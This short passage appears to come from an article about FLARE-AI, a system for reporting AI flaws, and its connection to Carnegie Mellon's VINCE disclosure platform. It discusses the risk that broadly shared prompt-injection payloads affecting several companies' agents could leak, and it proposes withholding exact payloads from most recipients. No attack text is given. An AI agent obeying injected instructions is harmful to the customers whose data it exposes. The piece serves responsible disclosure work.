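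When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration, Zhu and colleagues said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly and that they were working to connect the rest. Carnegie Mellon describes the link to VINCE as in place, but neither account mentions a prompt injection flaw that was reported through the form and then disclosed in a public notice.

Sending one report to many organisations lets more people see it before there is a fix. If the report includes a payload that works on several companies' agents, a leak from any recipient could expose the customers of all those companies. A researcher could reduce this risk by describing the attack's conditions and impact to every recipient and giving the exact payload only to those who need it to test a fix.
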